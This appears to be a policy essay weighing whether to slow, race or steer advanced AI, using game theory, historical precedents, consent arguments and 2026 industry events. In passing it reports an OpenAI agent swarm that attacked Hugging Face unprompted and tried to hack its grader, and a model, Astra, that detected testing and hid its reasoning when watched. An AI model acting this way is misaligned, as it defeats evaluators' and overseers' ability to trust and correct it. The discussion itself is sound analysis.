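Even if the Mechanize essay is right, its argument rules out only refusing a technology altogether. The essay accepts that people can delay a technology and regulate its use. It opposes delay on the separate ground that full automation would bring medical cures and great wealth, which delay would postpone. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago rejects its determinism altogether and thinks people can still influence which technologies they develop.

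### When it pays to race

The argument from rivalry is harder to answer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but also that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

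Grace doubts that AI fits this pattern. She imagines two players who each own ten units of wealth and can spend one unit to build a weapon. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other owns. In a second version of the game, both players lose everything if either player builds. In a third, this happens only half the time. The table gives one player's average gain or loss.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
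|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is always the better choice when there is no danger and always the worse one when destruction is certain. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both will refrain if they trust each other and build if they don't.

The thresholds follow from the same numbers. If the chance of destruction is *p*, building alone brings an average of 9 − 20*p*, which beats refraining only when *p* is below 45%. If the rival is already building, joining in brings −1 − 10*p* instead of −10, which is better until *p* reaches 90%. Counting extinction as a loss of 100 units instead of ten brings the first threshold down to about 8% and leaves the second at 90%. The second doesn't move because the rival has already exposed both players to the danger. (The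 game assumes that a second project adds no danger of its own, which is doubtful.)

Fear of a rival can keep a race going at levels of risk that would deter anyone from starting one. A government in this position needs good evidence that the other side has stopped, so inspection matters a great deal. The belief that AI is inevitable also does harm, because anyone who is sure that a rival will build it has a reason to build it too.

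Grace made up her payoffs, and real players disagree about the risk. A president who puts it at 2% will see an arms race, while a scientific adviser who thinks it is much higher will see a suicide pact. Grace hopes that spreading good information would achieve much of what a treaty would. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any agreement, because they know it would do them no good. She guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would slow progress considerably. Several of those leaders have since said publicly that the danger is serious, but their companies have mostly kept going. They may not be convinced enough, but they also seem to need some assurance that the others will slow down too.

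Grace also questions whether racing helps a careful developer even when a rival won't stop. In one of her models, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of making a mediocre future permanent. The rival spends everything on speed, but the careful developer still does best by spending everything on safety. This gives up an even chance of building AGI first, but half the benefit of the safety work reaches the rival, who then wins with a safer system. The result depends on the rival using that work, and she claims only that the right speed is far from obvious.

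### Four technologies that people held back

*Human germline editing* means altering an embryo's genes in a way its descendants will inherit. Scientists have had a cheap method, CRISPR, since 2012. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had used it to edit the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Apart from that case, researchers have largely refrained for over a decade. Laws and professional disgrace deter them, the method can make unintended changes, and couples who fear passing on a disease can often screen embryos instead. Grace finds it significant that very different countries became similarly cautious without a treaty, though the technology might have made them more competitive.

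Some of this applies to AI. Scientists' careers depend on the good opinion of colleagues in both fields, and fear of an uncontrollable machine isn't limited to one culture. But a better AI model brings in money within weeks, while an edited child takes twenty years to grow up. A rogue AI developer might also affect everyone, rather than the few families a rogue geneticist affects.

Human cloning has seemed possible since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Many countries forbid it, and most people find the idea repellent. Barnett and his co-authors concede that cloning looks like a real exception to their rule, but they reply that a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. That is a fair point about AI that works as intended,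 but it has less force against AI that would probably kill its makers, since a country gains nothing from building that, however quickly it arrives.

Nuclear power was already profitable and in wide use when many countries turned against it. In the United States, high costs, strict regulation and public fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island kept regulators from approving the construction of any new reactor until 2012. The existing plants kept running and still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. So one country held back a valuable technology for more than thirty years, but others kept building reactors, including France through the 1980s and China today.

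The Mechanize essay attributes this to the available substitutes. Americans who gave up new reactors could burn coal and gas at about the same price. The substitutes for AGI are human labour, which costs more, and narrower AI tools, which might do much of what people want from AGI in fields such as medicine. The better those tools become, the easier it will be to do without AGI. Like power stations, data centres are large and conspicuous and need local permission, so neighbours and planning officials can delay them even where national politicians won't.

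The ban on nuclear explosions is the best test of the claim about military advantage, because a country that stops testing gives up better weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996. By 2023 it had 186 signatories and a working network of monitoring stations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Joint Civil Society Statement to the 13th Article XIV Conference* (2023). It has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified. North Korea tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* credits the treaty with a worldwide norm that has made new warhead designs harder to develop, though it warns of new threats to that norm.

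Two conditions made it possible to halt nuclear testing. First, an underground explosion shakes the earth, so a country that cheats is likely to be caught. Second, the main nuclear powers had already carried out hundreds of tests and kept their arsenals, so they gave up little by stopping. AI partly meets the first condition, since a very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but a small improvement in software produces no such physical sign. AI meets the second only if countries can keep and use the AI they already have, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed halt would allow.

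The spread of nuclear weapons is a less comforting precedent. Nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them, and Grace counts this as a success for coordination. But if a single reckless superintelligence could end the human race, limiting the builders to nine would not be enough.

There is therefore little historical precedent for a permanent, worldwide refusal of a technology as useful as AI is expected to be. Delays of ten to thirty years are much better documented, and Plan A and some of Bostrom's more cautious cases call for delays of about that length.

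### Political will in late 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say the world has no way to deliberately set the pace for all developers at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create one, but don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

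This modesty made the letter easy to sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. A little under half the signatories were from Anthropic. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Signatories disagree about what should follow. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed promised to fight any pause that threatened to become permanent. Nate Soares complained that the letter plays down the danger. He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

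The letter asks for help from a government that says it doesn't want to slow AI down. President Trump told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that people had to be careful with its bad elements. His administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so his remarks cover much more than the machines Bostrom means.

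In practice, the same government has already held AI back. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These measures applied only to finished models, so companies could still train new ones, but they show that officials can quickly stop a leading company when they see a specific danger.

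The White House has preferred voluntary promises for the industry as a whole. On 29 September, according to NDTV Profit, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. It covers how carefully the companies work but not how fast, so it doesn't assure any of them that they could slow down without rivals overtaking them.

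Talks with China have gone further than the speeches suggest. The two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi wanted the two countries to work together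 to keep AI under human control.

None of this limits the development of AI. In the terms of Grace's game, the two governments are learning to watch each other while both continue to build. The United States will keep restricting sales of its best chips to China, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the dispute over chips unresolved. But two governments that are wary of each other would need shared testing methods and a channel for reporting accidents, among other things, before they could agree to slow down.

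Public opinion seems to be more cautious than government policy. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He relies on press reports of American opinion in 2023 and British opinion in 2025. The British report was about support for stricter rules, which a person can want without wanting AI to arrive later. An open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, addresses delay more directly. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The letter had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. This shows that many people care about the question, but because people choose whether to sign, it doesn't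 show what the rest of the public thinks.

In an older British survey that Grace cites, people's views of AI depended heavily on what they were asked about. It tested how a nationally representative sample reacted to eight common stories about what AI might do. Six caused more concern than excitement, and the exceptions were stories in which AI makes life easier or longer. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops.

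### Whose permission

Häggström asks his readers to imagine that they are in a taxi with their family when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company who releases an ever more powerful model is in the driver's position, with three differences: the benefits and the possible losses are both vastly greater, nobody knows the odds, and the company head doesn't ask the people at risk.

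A few people have taken a chance with the whole world once before. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, some physicists on the project wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied this and judged it very unlikely, though their written report, dated 1946, still called for more work on the question. The test went ahead without the rest of humanity knowing there was a decision to make.

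A doctor needs each patient's informed consent, and any patient can refuse. Häggström sees that this rule can't simply be applied to superintelligence, because if each of eight billion people had a veto, a single refusal would prohibit it. The same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made the world rich. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. In his later essay on Bostrom, he puts the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks companies need this consent even if nobody dies, because success would transform every trade and much of ordinary life.

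The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might remove other dangers to humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Voters who approved one model would not have approved the other 34, so a meaningful vote would have to cover the whole programme.

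Häggström complains that Bostrom, in his paper on the timing of superintelligence, calculates what would be good for people and never asks what they want. He suspects that an ordinary person, offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030, would think the offer was crazy. He considers it paternalistic to answer that people are confused about their own interests and that the calculation shows what they would want on reflection. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that could lead to everyone's death.

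The charge is partly fair. Bostrom takes some preferences into account, such as people's aversion to risk, but not their wish for humanity to go on, and he says nothing about permission. He replied to earlier critics that he was only working out one moral view. That reply defends the calculation, but it also means that nobody can use the result to justify a launch without a further argument about who is entitled to order it.

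Häggström's account of what people prefer is a guess. The British survey suggests that longer life is one of the few things people like about AI, but its stories didn't include a chance of extinction. A useful poll would state the size of the risk, the likely gain, and what people could expect if they waited ten years. The answers might differ greatly between people in a hospital ward and people in a school, for reasons set out in Bostrom's model.

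### The people who die during a delay

Bostrom's side could answer Häggström that none of the 170,000 people who die each day agreed to die so that safety researchers could have more time. If superintelligent medicine would have saved them, a government that forbids it has also imposed its decision on them without their consent.

This is a serious point, because regulators can wrong people by making them wait. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. A parent whose child died of the infection in 1990 could reasonably ask who gave the regulators the right to prevent those trials.

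The reply works against a universal veto. If nobody may impose a deadly risk on anyone without that person's consent, and both launching and waiting impose such a risk, then both are forbidden. But Häggström had already given up the veto and asked for a majority instead, and the reply is much weaker against that demand. People who are dying can vote like anyone else, and they may persuade others to vote with them. That people will also die if we wait is a reason to let the public weigh the two dangers, but it doesn't give a company the right to do so for them.

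Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery supports the same conclusion. A surgeon has to ask the patient before operating, however sure he is that she will die otherwise. Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who refuse. A volunteer in a vaccine trial bears most of the risk herself, which is much of the reason the ban on trials seems so hard to defend. An early launch of superintelligence could cost a healthy ten-year-old in Peru her life, though she would gain little from it.

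The strength of the reply depends on the size of the danger. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. About that many people die of all causes every 70 minutes. If the risk were that small and superintelligence could prevent most deaths, delaying the launch for a world vote would lead to far more deaths than launching, and would be hard to justify. A 10% risk amounts to 800 million deaths, nearly as many as occur in thirteen years. Häggström puts the present risk above 10%, and he thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything. Otherwise, people who want to launch could avoid needing permission by giving a low estimate themselves.

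Nobody has a way to hold the vote Häggström describes. Americans can vote on their government's AI policy, but few choose a president for that reason, and people in Nigeria or Brazil have no say in it. An agreement between Trump and Xi would bind the countries with the strongest AI industries without showing what most Chinese citizens want. A treaty that many national parliaments had debated and approved would come closer to Häggström's standard, though it would still leave out children and everyone who lives under a dictatorship. Some people in the industry accept that the decision should be democratic. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that the company itself had said democratic processes should determine the pace of AI. He added that voters can't make such decisions unless companies tell them what they are building and how fast.

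Until such a vote is held, development continues by default, and nobody has consented to that either. Waiting and launching can each be a mistake, and either mistake is permanent for the people it kills. But if a majority votes to wait and regrets it, the survivors can vote again the next year, while a launch that goes wrong leaves no one to reconsider. This is a good reason to require a larger majority for launching than for waiting. It is also a reason to give any decision to wait an expiry date, so that its supporters have to defend it again to people who may die waiting.

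## Going faster, or changing which technologies come first

Accelerationists think technology has done so much good that builders shouldn't have to ask permission, and that anyone who wants to delay it should have to justify the delay. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by the American technology investor Marc Andreessen. He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. By accelerationism he means a deliberate effort to drive technology forward. He believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, a form of murder.

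Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and favours faster technological development. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a pseudonymous co-author claim that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy. They argue that intelligent civilisations do this very well, so people should help them expand, whether or not the intelligence is biological. But a tendency in nature is no reason to approve of where it leads, just as a forest fire isn't good because it releases energy much faster than a living forest does. And if the universe does have this tendency, it doesn't need our help to continue.

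Matthew Barnett makes a more sober case: he wants people to weigh the costs of delaying AI against the benefits, as they would for other policy questions. He doubts that developers would use extra time well, and expects a pause to require surveillance and state control far more burdensome than the rules on nuclear weapons. He accepts some regulation, but would rather give AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society, and restrain any person or AI that threatens violence. Weighing costs and benefits is sensible, but it doesn't in itself favour speed. Under ordinary policy, manufacturers of drugs and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before selling them.

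### Wealth and health

Andreessen's main evidence is economic history. New crops and farming methods reduced famine, vaccines prevented epidemics and electric light let people do more after dark, and he concludes that more technology can solve any material problem. The record is impressive, but in each case enough people survived the problem to invent a solution, and nobody would be left to do that if an AI killed everyone.

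He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Almost all the rest goes to other people, often through lower prices. This is good evidence that ordinary inventions benefit many people besides their inventors. But companies may also bear only a small share of the harm they cause. A company worth a trillion dollars can lose no more than that, however much damage its AI does, so it may take risks that are bad for everyone else.

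Andreessen expects jobs to survive because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one because her time is scarce and worth more in court. But an AI company can run more copies of its AI lawyer. If another copy costs 50 cents an hour, no employer will pay a person more than that for the same work. Everyone might then have a job and still earn too little to live on. Wages rose over the past 300 years while machines still needed people to run them, so that history is weak evidence about what will happen to wages when machines can run without people.

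Some of the gains also don't require more capable AI. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the present ones. She thinks these models alone could transform medicine and science. The case for speed therefore depends on what future models would add and how soon doctors and businesses could use it.

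### Precaution and its costs

Nuclear power is the accelerationists' best example of caution doing harm. Andreessen recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, and blames "bad ideas" for stopping them. Americans burned coal instead, and coal pollution kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity, so their fear of reactors probably made them less safe.

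Caution has also saved people, though its successes are harder to see. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration, kept demanding more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but in fewer than twenty in the United States. Thousands of American families would have been harmed if she had approved it, and most of them never had reason to think about the danger they avoided.

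The two cases differ in what regulators could have known. By the 1970s, they could have compared the records of coal smoke and working reactors. Kelsey was reviewing a drug whose effects on unborn children nobody had properly studied. Nobody has operated a superintelligence, so it resembles the drug more than the reactors. The nuclear example is a better argument against restricting the AI tools that people already use, because years of experience with them may show that the alternative is more dangerous.

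### Learning from use

Developers often say that they learn how to make AI safe by releasing it and seeing what goes wrong. Aviation became safe partly this way, as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. He compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well.

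This kind of learning requires failures that people can notice and survive, and enough time to act on them. If a fault takes six months to appear and a company releases a new model every two months, it will have released three more models by the time it learns of the fault. More capable models may also hide their faults. According to Rodriguez, testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

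Gaining experience with AI is a good reason to build and study somewhat more capable systems, but a weak reason to hurry, because a developer that spends a year studying each model learns more from it than one that replaces it after two months.

### Rivalry between states

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this worry about who wins, because authoritarian states could use AI against their own citizens and other countries.

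This argument depends on how far behind the rivals are and on what a lead is worth. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position. If he is right, the United States can use some of its lead to work on safety. It can also protect that lead without going faster. Suppose an American company needs one year to reach some level of AI and its Chinese rival needs two. If chip restrictions mean the rival needs three, the American company could take an extra year and still finish a year ahead. Amodei has endorsed three bills of this kind. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, lawmakers are trying to attach them to defence legislation before the end of 2026.

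Going faster may not widen America's lead, because each advance may also help rivals, who can steal models, copy published methods or train their own systems on a leader's output. A lead also does little good if the leader can't control the systems it has built.

### Putting protection first

Steering aims to change the order in which technologies arrive rather than their overall speed. Its main method is *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in 2002. Someone who favours it may want one field to go faster and another slower.

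Engineered viruses are one example of why the order of technologies matters. The blogger Noah Smith, who says he loves AI, sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing such viruses. Cleaning indoor air could protect people, either with better filters or with ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses but appear to be harmless to people in the room. Suppose that AI will let small groups make a deadly virus by 2032, that most buildings won't have clean air until 2036, and that in each year between those dates there is a 3% chance that someone causes a catastrophe. The table shows how different policies, starting at the end of 2026, would change the danger in this invented example.

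| Policy | Virus becomes possible | Buildings have clean air | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2032 | 2036 | 11.5% |
| All technology twice as fast | 2029 | 2031 | 5.9% |
| All technology half as fast | 2038 | 2046 | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI two years later | 2034 | 2036 | 5.9% |
| Clean air four years earlier | 2032 | 2032 | close to zero |

Accelerationists are right that slowing all technology makes this risk worse, as it does the state risks that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. But doubling the pace of all technology only halves the time of exposure, while giving clean air a four-year head start removes it. The lamps protect people only once they are in use. A government could gain those four years by paying for safety trials, ordering lamps in bulk so that factories expand, and installing them in hospitals and airports before anyone has made a virus.

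Ord showed that moving all progress forward by a year may only bring the end of human history forward too. He therefore recommends advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. For example, developing clean-air technology a year early doesn't make a deadly virus arrive any sooner.

Tools for slowing AI can themselves be protective technologies. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, want the United States to prepare now in case it needs to slow AI research done by AI. They look for measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They hope that with enough preparation, AI could progress faster and spread more widely than it does today, with the risks still under control. Tools for checking what other countries' data centres are doing would help, but only if engineers finished them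 before governments needed them.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to combine enthusiasm for technology with this concern about which technologies come first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), written partly in response to Andreessen, he calls his position d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He agrees that technology has made life much better, but thinks people have to choose its direction because profit alone won't favour the technologies that keep them safe.

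Buterin wants to speed up protection against disease, physical disasters, cyberattacks and false information. He cares about decentralisation because he fears two opposite outcomes. If attack is easy, small groups can do enormous harm. If a single company or world government takes charge to prevent that, it may become a tyranny. Better defences reduce both dangers, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. He compares this to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it defend itself without ruling its neighbours.

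Defences of this kind might not stop a superintelligence. An AI that understood people and machines much better than humans do could look for a weakness that nobody had thought to protect. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered addressing this risk by making AI companies and users liable for harm. If that proved inadequate, governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. So defensive acceleration may include a severe slowdown of the most dangerous work.

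### Direction when nobody expects extinction

Grace thinks care could matter more than speed even if AI had no chance of killing everyone. In a post for AI Impacts, her research group, she points out that people will use the systems they build now to shape the next ones. If the first machines with human-level abilities were detailed copies of human brains, she would expect a very different future from one that began with systems like GPT. People who push for speed are in effect accepting the first future they can reach, when others might be much better.

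Nuclear power is an example on a smaller scale. American power companies adopted a reactor design the navy had already developed for submarines. Engineers, suppliers and regulators grew used to it, and rival designs had difficulty catching up even where they had advantages. An early choice about AI could be just as hard to reverse.

Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize would reply that physical limits and economic incentives leave few real choices. They may be right about the order of many inventions, but people still decide who controls an invention and what rules apply. Barnett's doubt about how people would use extra time is harder to answer. A government could use that time to protect existing companies or make AI serve narrow interests. Grace's argument supports delay only if people use the time to compare possible futures and have some way to choose among them.

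*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a reason to make some of these choices early, arguing that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The bombing of Hiroshima came six years and eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. At ten times the pace, the gap would have been eight months. New weapons, AI-supported dictatorships and claims to resources in space could then arrive faster than parliaments could respond. People would also have to decide how to treat digital minds that might deserve moral concern.

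MacAskill and Moorhouse would like AI tools that help people reason and make decisions together to arrive early, along with safeguards against any small group taking power. A common reply is that people should concentrate on building a trustworthy superintelligence and let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for such help, but others may arise before it exists or depend on who controls it. If a country had already become an AI-supported dictatorship, its people could not expect their rulers to use AI to restore democracy.

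### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons why companies should now slow the improvement of their most capable models. He shares the fear in the employees' July letter that automated AI research could outrun human control. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI agents, without being instructed to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if companies used them for alignment research.

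He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much like that of employees.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones and ways to check that everyone complies.

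Sam Altman supported the call and promised similar access at OpenAI. Alberto reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about AI that improves its successors inside a company. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

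Access for outsiders has made the most progress. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement from October in which six METR employees have offices at Anthropic, company computers and access to many internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally protected information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly challenge these cuts. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, whereas governments appoint the supervisors who work on banks' premises.

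Neither companies nor governments have agreed on a limit on the pace of AI development, and in November Amodei called for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work.

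A 90-day wait would matter most if AI made development extremely fast. If a new generation takes a year, the wait lengthens that by at most a quarter. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the wait would limit a company to three or four generations a year instead of 26. But a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model.

Regulators would therefore need a common measure of capability. OpenAI has suggested combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code. The two companies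 also disagree about who should set the limits. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on them, whereas Amodei wants them set by law.

Anthropic has adopted a milder version of some of his proposals. It has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and will try waiting 14 days before using new models to help build stronger ones. The same month, Anthropic announced two new models with better coding and reasoning.

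### Telling protection from danger

Differential development is easiest when a technology protects people even if their enemies have it too. Air filters, for example, don't make terrorists more dangerous. But software that finds security flaws can help a defender repair a system or an attacker break in. It favours the defender only if the defender gets it first, or can repair the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A hospital that can't switch off its computers for an update may be attacked before it can install a repair that already exists.

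AI research often carries the same mix of benefit and risk. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably may prevent an accident, but it also makes the model more profitable and more useful to a dictator. Amodei's waiting period would exempt safety work, yet a model that gets better at writing monitoring software will also get better at writing training software. A regulator would have to decide which of the two the model was really working on.

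Strict rules could also stop valuable work. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. But he warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to bans on ordinary uses of AI in research, including in medicine. Engineers have long used AI to improve AI, and he sees an important difference between using AI as a tool and letting it run the company.

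Uncertainty about mixed technologies is a reason to start with the clear cases, such as clean air, disease monitoring and locks on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. For the rest, controlling who has access, and when, may be easier than sorting whole fields into safe and dangerous. For example, software companies could receive a tool for finding flaws a few months before everyone else, so that they have time to fix the flaws it finds.

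### Steering from the front

Amodei believes a careful company leading the field can improve its rivals' behavior. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies usually then become more interested in those practices. OpenAI's promise to match the access Anthropic gives evaluators is a public example of such influence. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

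In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly.

Suppose such a company makes superintelligence arrive two years earlier, and safety research would otherwise have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 5% a year. If the risk would have been 20% at the later date, it is about 22% at the earlier one. To make up for this, the company's example must reduce the risk by about a tenth. If its practices spread and cut the risk by a third, the risk falls to about 15%, and leading was worthwhile. If rivals copy only its models, the risk stays at about 22%, and the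 company has made catastrophe more likely.

Nobody has measured these effects, but the delay at Anthropic is small compared with its recent acceleration. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, a year with a complete six-week stop would still produce about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be true because a delay that sets one company back against its rivals may hardly slow the field.

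Money increases the pressure to keep going. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Those investors expect it to compete. Rodriguez notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protections. Amodei's proposed law matters more than his company's own delay because an outside authority that could stop every company at the same capability level would relieve some of that pressure. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi replies that Amodei hasn't explained how the company would find that out.

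## Keeping human life as it is

A few people would rather leave human life roughly as it is and never build advanced AI. H.F., the pseudonymous forum writer who asked why people don't simply go on living as they do now, imagined a future in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species on Earth for more than 10,000 years. In this future, nobody builds AGI, or governments ban it, and narrower AI hardly advances. Nobody uploads a mind to a computer or redesigns the human body, and medicine lengthens life only modestly. Everyone in every generation grows up, ages and dies within about a hundred years.

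Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought this future undesirable, or at least worse than what people should aim for. Yet it would contain about 1.3 trillion lives at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, roughly ten times as many as there have been so far. On the person-affecting view, it is disappointing because everyone now alive would still die after a normal lifespan. On the impersonal view, 1.3 trillion lives is a tiny number compared with the 10³⁸ per century that Bostrom thought a settled supercluster could support. Anyone defending H.F.'s world has to argue that a future can be good enough without being the longest or largest possible.

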